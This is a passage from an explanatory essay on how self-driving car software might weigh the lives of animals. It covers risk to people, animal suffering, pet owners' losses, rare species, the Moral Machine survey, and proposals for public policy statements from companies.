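| The owner's loss | Slower on streets with many pets | Harder for a dog than for a raccoon | Stop and try to find the owner |
| The survival of a species | Slower only where and when a rare species crosses | Hard for a rare animal, if the software can recognize it | Stop if the animal may survive, and alert a wildlife agency |

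#### Only risk to people

The best argument for counting only people is that hard braking puts passengers and the people in the car behind at some risk, which they have not agreed to bear for an animal's sake. A company can also base its numbers on crash records, which a regulator can check. The policy already protects many large animals, because hitting them is dangerous or expensive.

Software that weighed passengers' time against the cost of collisions would not slow cars down very often. Suppose a car covers 6 miles of rural road at dusk at 45 mph instead of 65. The trip takes about 2.5 minutes longer, which costs $0.82 if the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour. A deer collision costs $14,000 on average in injuries and damage, so slowing down pays only if it prevents at least one collision in about 17,000 trips. At the national rate of one animal claim per two million miles, there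 is one claim in about 330,000 trips of this length. The car should therefore slow down only where the risk is about 20 times the average, even if the lower speed prevents every collision.

The view is hard to defend in the case of a cat asleep on an empty street. If steering around the cat takes one second and its death counts for nothing, the car should drive over it. A defender could count the passengers' distress, but that would give no reason to avoid the cat when the car is empty. Most people would probably still want the car to steer around it, which suggests that they give the cat's life some weight of its own.

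#### The animal itself

The animal ethicist Peter Singer and his co-author Yip Fai Tse base their argument on animals' capacity for pain. Vertebrates have nervous systems similar to ours and react to injury much as people do, and painkillers reduce these reactions. Singer and Tse conclude that animals' interests matter morally, and note that a European Union treaty and several national laws already recognize animals as sentient.

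Many people who accept this would still count an animal for less than a person. Singer and Tse reject giving an animal's interests less weight because of its species alone, and call for "equal consideration of similar interests". On their view, if a broken leg hurts a dog as much as it hurts a person, the two pains count equally. But they don't hold that all lives matter equally, because some beings may have more significant interests in continuing to live. A developer could therefore accept their view and still give a child's death a much higher penalty than a dog's.

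They argue that automation removes an old excuse for roadkill, which one might defend as unavoidable because human drivers often can't react in time to an animal. If software can avoid many of these deaths with little burden on people, they say, the companies that write it have a new duty to do so. They also worry that a fleet that merely copies human drivers would set a norm that is hard to change later.

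*AI Alignment*, a paper by Singer, Tse, Soenke Ziesche and a fourth author, relies on a weaker premise, that we should prevent harm to animals when this does not involve significant costs. That would cover steering around the sleeping cat, but it would not settle how much of a delay at dusk counts as significant. If a developer added another $14,000 (an invented figure) for the deer's own life, the car in the example above should slow down wherever the risk is at least 10 times the average, instead of 20.

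Oliver Bendel has researched the effects of robots and AI on animals for several years, according to Robophilosophy's *AI Ethics and Animals*. In a passage that Tran and colleagues quote, he says that animals that encounter such machines are capable of suffering and are often "disturbed, irritated and scared", as well as injured or killed. If fear counts as harm, a car that frightens a dog by stopping an inch away has harmed it, so slowing down early would be better than a perfectly timed hard stop.

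The hardest problem for this view is deciding which animals to leave out. Singer and Tse's example is the seasonal migration of crabs on Christmas Island and in parts of Cuba and Colombia, where a short drive may kill or injure hundreds. They argue that the large number of crabs makes up for our doubt about whether crabs feel pain. Suppose a crab's death would carry a penalty of 0.5 if crabs feel pain, and the chance that they do is 10%. Each crab then counts for 0.05, far too little to justify a hard stop. But 300 crabs add up to 15, which could justify turning back, though a planner that discards small objects would not count them at all.

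Singer and Tse accept that nobody would buy a car that refuses to make ordinary trips, and that a company that goes too far beyond its customers' ethical views could lose business to less ethical rivals. They suggest starting with animals that are easy to identify.

#### Pets and their owners

A developer can give pets a weight without deciding whether animals matter in themselves. A dog's death may cause its owner months of grief, and the company already has to respect the owner's interests. This argument is probably the easiest to make to a skeptical manager, since pet owners can complain, sue and stop using the service.

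A car can rarely tell whether a cat has an owner. If 60% of the cats on a street have one, a developer who counts only owners' losses would give every cat there 60% of the weight of a known pet. Strays would then happen to get much the same protection as pets. They would lose that protection if the software learned to recognize collars, although an injury hurts a cat just as much without one.

On this view, guide dogs deserve more weight than ordinary pets because an injured dog can leave its handler unable to travel safely. Tran and colleagues cite interviews in which handlers said their dogs struggle to judge the speed and direction of quiet electric cars. An automated electric taxi should therefore slow down early for a guide dog instead of relying on the dog to wait.

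#### Rare species

Conservation is a reason to protect some animals far more than others. One death removes 0.3% of a population of 300 but makes almost no difference to a population of millions of deer. Extinction is also permanent. One expert asked Tran and colleagues whose life is more important when there are billions of people and only a few hundred members of some species.

Another of their experts pointed out that a species is not sentient and "only the individuals are". Conservation and animal welfare can therefore conflict, as when Australian authorities cull wild horses to protect native frogs. Conservation alone gives no reason to brake for an invasive animal, however much it can suffer.

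It is difficult for a moving car to recognize a rare species in time to brake, so a map of where the species crosses would often help more than a higher penalty for hitting it. Developers would need ecologists to draw the map. One team used thermal cameras to look for cassowaries, large flightless birds, and learned only later that the birds aren't active at night. Slowing every car at dusk would therefore do little to protect them.

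A developer could combine these views by adding up the risk to people, the animal's suffering, the owner's loss and the harm to the species, but would then have to justify a number for each of the four instead of for just one.

### What the Moral Machine survey can settle

The largest survey on the subject, *The Moral Machine Experiment* by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, addressed a much narrower question. It collected 39.61 million decisions from visitors in 233 countries and territories to a website that opened in 2016. Each visitor saw an automated car that could not avoid killing someone and chose between the outcome of swerving and the outcome of staying on course. Two of the 13 dilemmas in each session set humans against pets, which were dogs and cats, the only animals included, so roughly 6 million decisions directly tested whether people would spare humans over pets.

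The researchers varied nine factors at once and measured the effect of each as a difference in probability. The difference for age was 0.49, which means that the younger group survived about three times in four. Sparing humans over pets was among the three strongest preferences, along with sparing more lives and sparing the young. The preference for humans over pets was noticeably weaker in a group made up mainly of Latin American countries and places with French influence, but overall it agrees with the German ethics commission's rule that human life comes first.

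In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that the survey forced people to discriminate. When British and American participants had to choose between killing men and killing women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was offered as a third option. Bigman and Gray did not test humans against animals. In a reply, Awad and colleagues reported data from 585,531 visitors who could move a slider to the midpoint to show that humans and pets should count equally. The answers still clearly favored humans. The sliders started at an estimate of each visitor's preference, which may have influenced the answers, but the pattern was the same among visitors who moved them.

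Most people, then, would almost certainly save a person before a dog. The stronger objection to setting policy from the Moral Machine survey is that this preference answers almost none of a developer's questions. The survey's dilemmas about pets had equal numbers on each side, and every death was certain. Someone who would always save the person may still want a car to brake hard for a dog when the only harm is a spilled coffee. Sütfeld and colleagues pose the harder question of whether a car should take a 5% risk of injuring a person to avoid almost certainly killing a dog. The survey has no data on choices like that.

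Its visitors were also self-selected, and most of those who gave personal details were men, often in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as decisive. Some of the preferences would make alarming rules. In their ranking of single characters, for example, a dog came slightly above a criminal.

Even if a survey sample is representative, what most people prefer may be wrong. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, a commentary on the experiment of the same name, Keeling (2017) objects to programming cars from people's measured judgments. *Goodness behind a wheel* reports that some researchers favor a compromise that combines the public's intuitions with expert judgment. For animals, the experts would have to include people who know how badly different species suffer in collisions, which most survey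 respondents have no reason to know.

### What a study of several species found

Besides reviewing 45 publications, Tran and colleagues analyzed 39 YouTube videos and 11 Reddit discussions about animals and automated machines, including cars, drones and delivery robots. They then interviewed eight experts for 30 to 45 minutes each. The experts included ecologists, animal behaviorists and researchers on automated vehicles.

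The team grouped its findings into five concerns: physical harm, changes in behavior such as stress, problems for people with service animals, ethics and regulation, and disturbance in cities. A collision penalty covers only physical harm, and no crash report would include a dog that panics whenever a delivery robot passes.

Fifteen of the videos showed road vehicles, mostly Teslas and Waymos. Successful detections were more common than failures, but in two videos Teslas using Full Self-Driving hit deer standing still at night. The screens inside Teslas showed deer as a small bird, a large cat or a pedestrian. One Tesla steered around a dead animal that never appeared on its screen, so the display doesn't reliably show what the software has detected. The videos can't give a detection rate, because people tend to post unusual events.

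The experts disagreed about how much different animals are worth, and some were frank about their reasons. One admitted to valuing a dog above a spider because dogs are cute and spiders are creepy. Eight people are too few to represent expert opinion, and one of them later became an author of the paper. Still, their disagreement makes it unlikely that a company could find the correct weight to give a dog in its software by asking a specialist.

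One expert thought automation could make these trade-offs more explicit, since developers can set animal avoidance as a parameter. The expert imagined a button that would let a user turn avoidance off and travel faster, though more animals would die. No carmaker is known to offer one, but the idea shows why several of the experts wanted regulators involved.

### Rare dilemmas and unstated human weights

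Engineers sometimes object that real dilemmas are too rare to matter. A car whose brakes fail as it approaches a child and a dog is mostly a hypothetical case, and Awad and colleagues concede that it is extremely hard to estimate how often such cases occur. Sütfeld and colleagues reply that a situation very unlikely for one car becomes likely across a large fleet. This is true, but a company could still reasonably spend its time improving brakes rather than working on these dilemmas.

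The same weights also affect ordinary driving. Sütfeld and colleagues count the decision to take a small risk when overtaking a cyclist as an ethical one. Choosing how fast to drive at dusk, or past parked cars that might hide a cat, is a similar decision. It involves giving up a little time for greater safety, not choosing between two victims. One of Tran's experts said, "you lose money because your deliveries will be slower".

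These choices are also far more frequent. Suppose a taxi passes an animal near the road once every 100 miles. A fleet driving 124 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's pace in 2025, would have 1.24 million such encounters annually. If a change in the weights altered the outcome of only one encounter in 10,000, it would change what happens to 124 animals a year.

Developers have months to decide how their software should weigh animals, and can consult a vet, while a driver who meets a squirrel has almost no time to think. In the virtual-reality experiment, some trials had one empty lane, so hitting the only obstacle was almost certainly a mistake. Participants did so in 2.8% of these trials when they had four seconds to decide and in 12.0% when they had one second. This difference in time is a reason to ask developers to state their weights, even though human drivers never state theirs and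 it may seem unfair to ask only companies whose cars might turn out to be safer.

Drivers differ in how they treat animals, so one person's indifference to cats affects a few streets. A fleet applies a single setting over millions of miles, and an update can change it overnight. *Goodness behind a wheel* notes that automated vehicles could pursue ethical goals more consistently than people do, but they would be just as consistent in pursuing a goal that left out cats.

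The objection does show that if a fleet hits fewer animals than careful drivers do on the same roads, it should not be taken off the road just because it does not publish the exact weight it gives animals. The public still needs enough information to check that comparison and to dispute the policy behind it.

### What a public statement should contain

A company could explain its policy on animals in two or three pages. A good statement would let an outsider show if the company had broken it. The figures in the right-hand column are invented.

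| Subject | Too vague to check | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Animals covered | "We care about all animals" | Dogs, cats and any wild animal taller than 20 cm, but nothing smaller |
| Risk to people | "People come first" | No hard braking for an animal if it adds more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone |
| Speed | "Our cars drive cautiously" | At most 45 mph from dusk to dawn on mapped deer crossings |
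| Braking | "Our cars respond to animals" | Up to 7 m/s² for a dog or cat if no vehicle is close behind |
| After an impact | "We take every incident seriously" | Stop, have staff check the cameras, and call a vet or wildlife rescuer within ten minutes |

The statement should also cover unidentified objects, since many animals reach the planner without a correct label. It should separate technical limits from value judgments. A company might say that its cars do not brake for frogs because it judges the delay to be too great, which is a decision people can dispute. If it says only that the sensors cannot detect frogs, better sensors would make that explanation obsolete, so the company should have to say what it will do when the sensors improve.

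Along with its promises, the company should publish the results of matched tests and the number of animals hit per million miles, including those that left no mark on the car. Singer and Tse point out that an animal cannot report what happened to it, so the system that caused the harm has to detect and record that harm. They would send the reports to regulators, animal protection organizations and pet owners as well as to the developers, who may have little incentive to act on them.

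The company should name the person who approved the policy and list the outside experts it consulted. It should publish the limits on any settings customers can change. If an update makes the cars brake later for dogs, the company should publish the new results before the update reaches the fleet.
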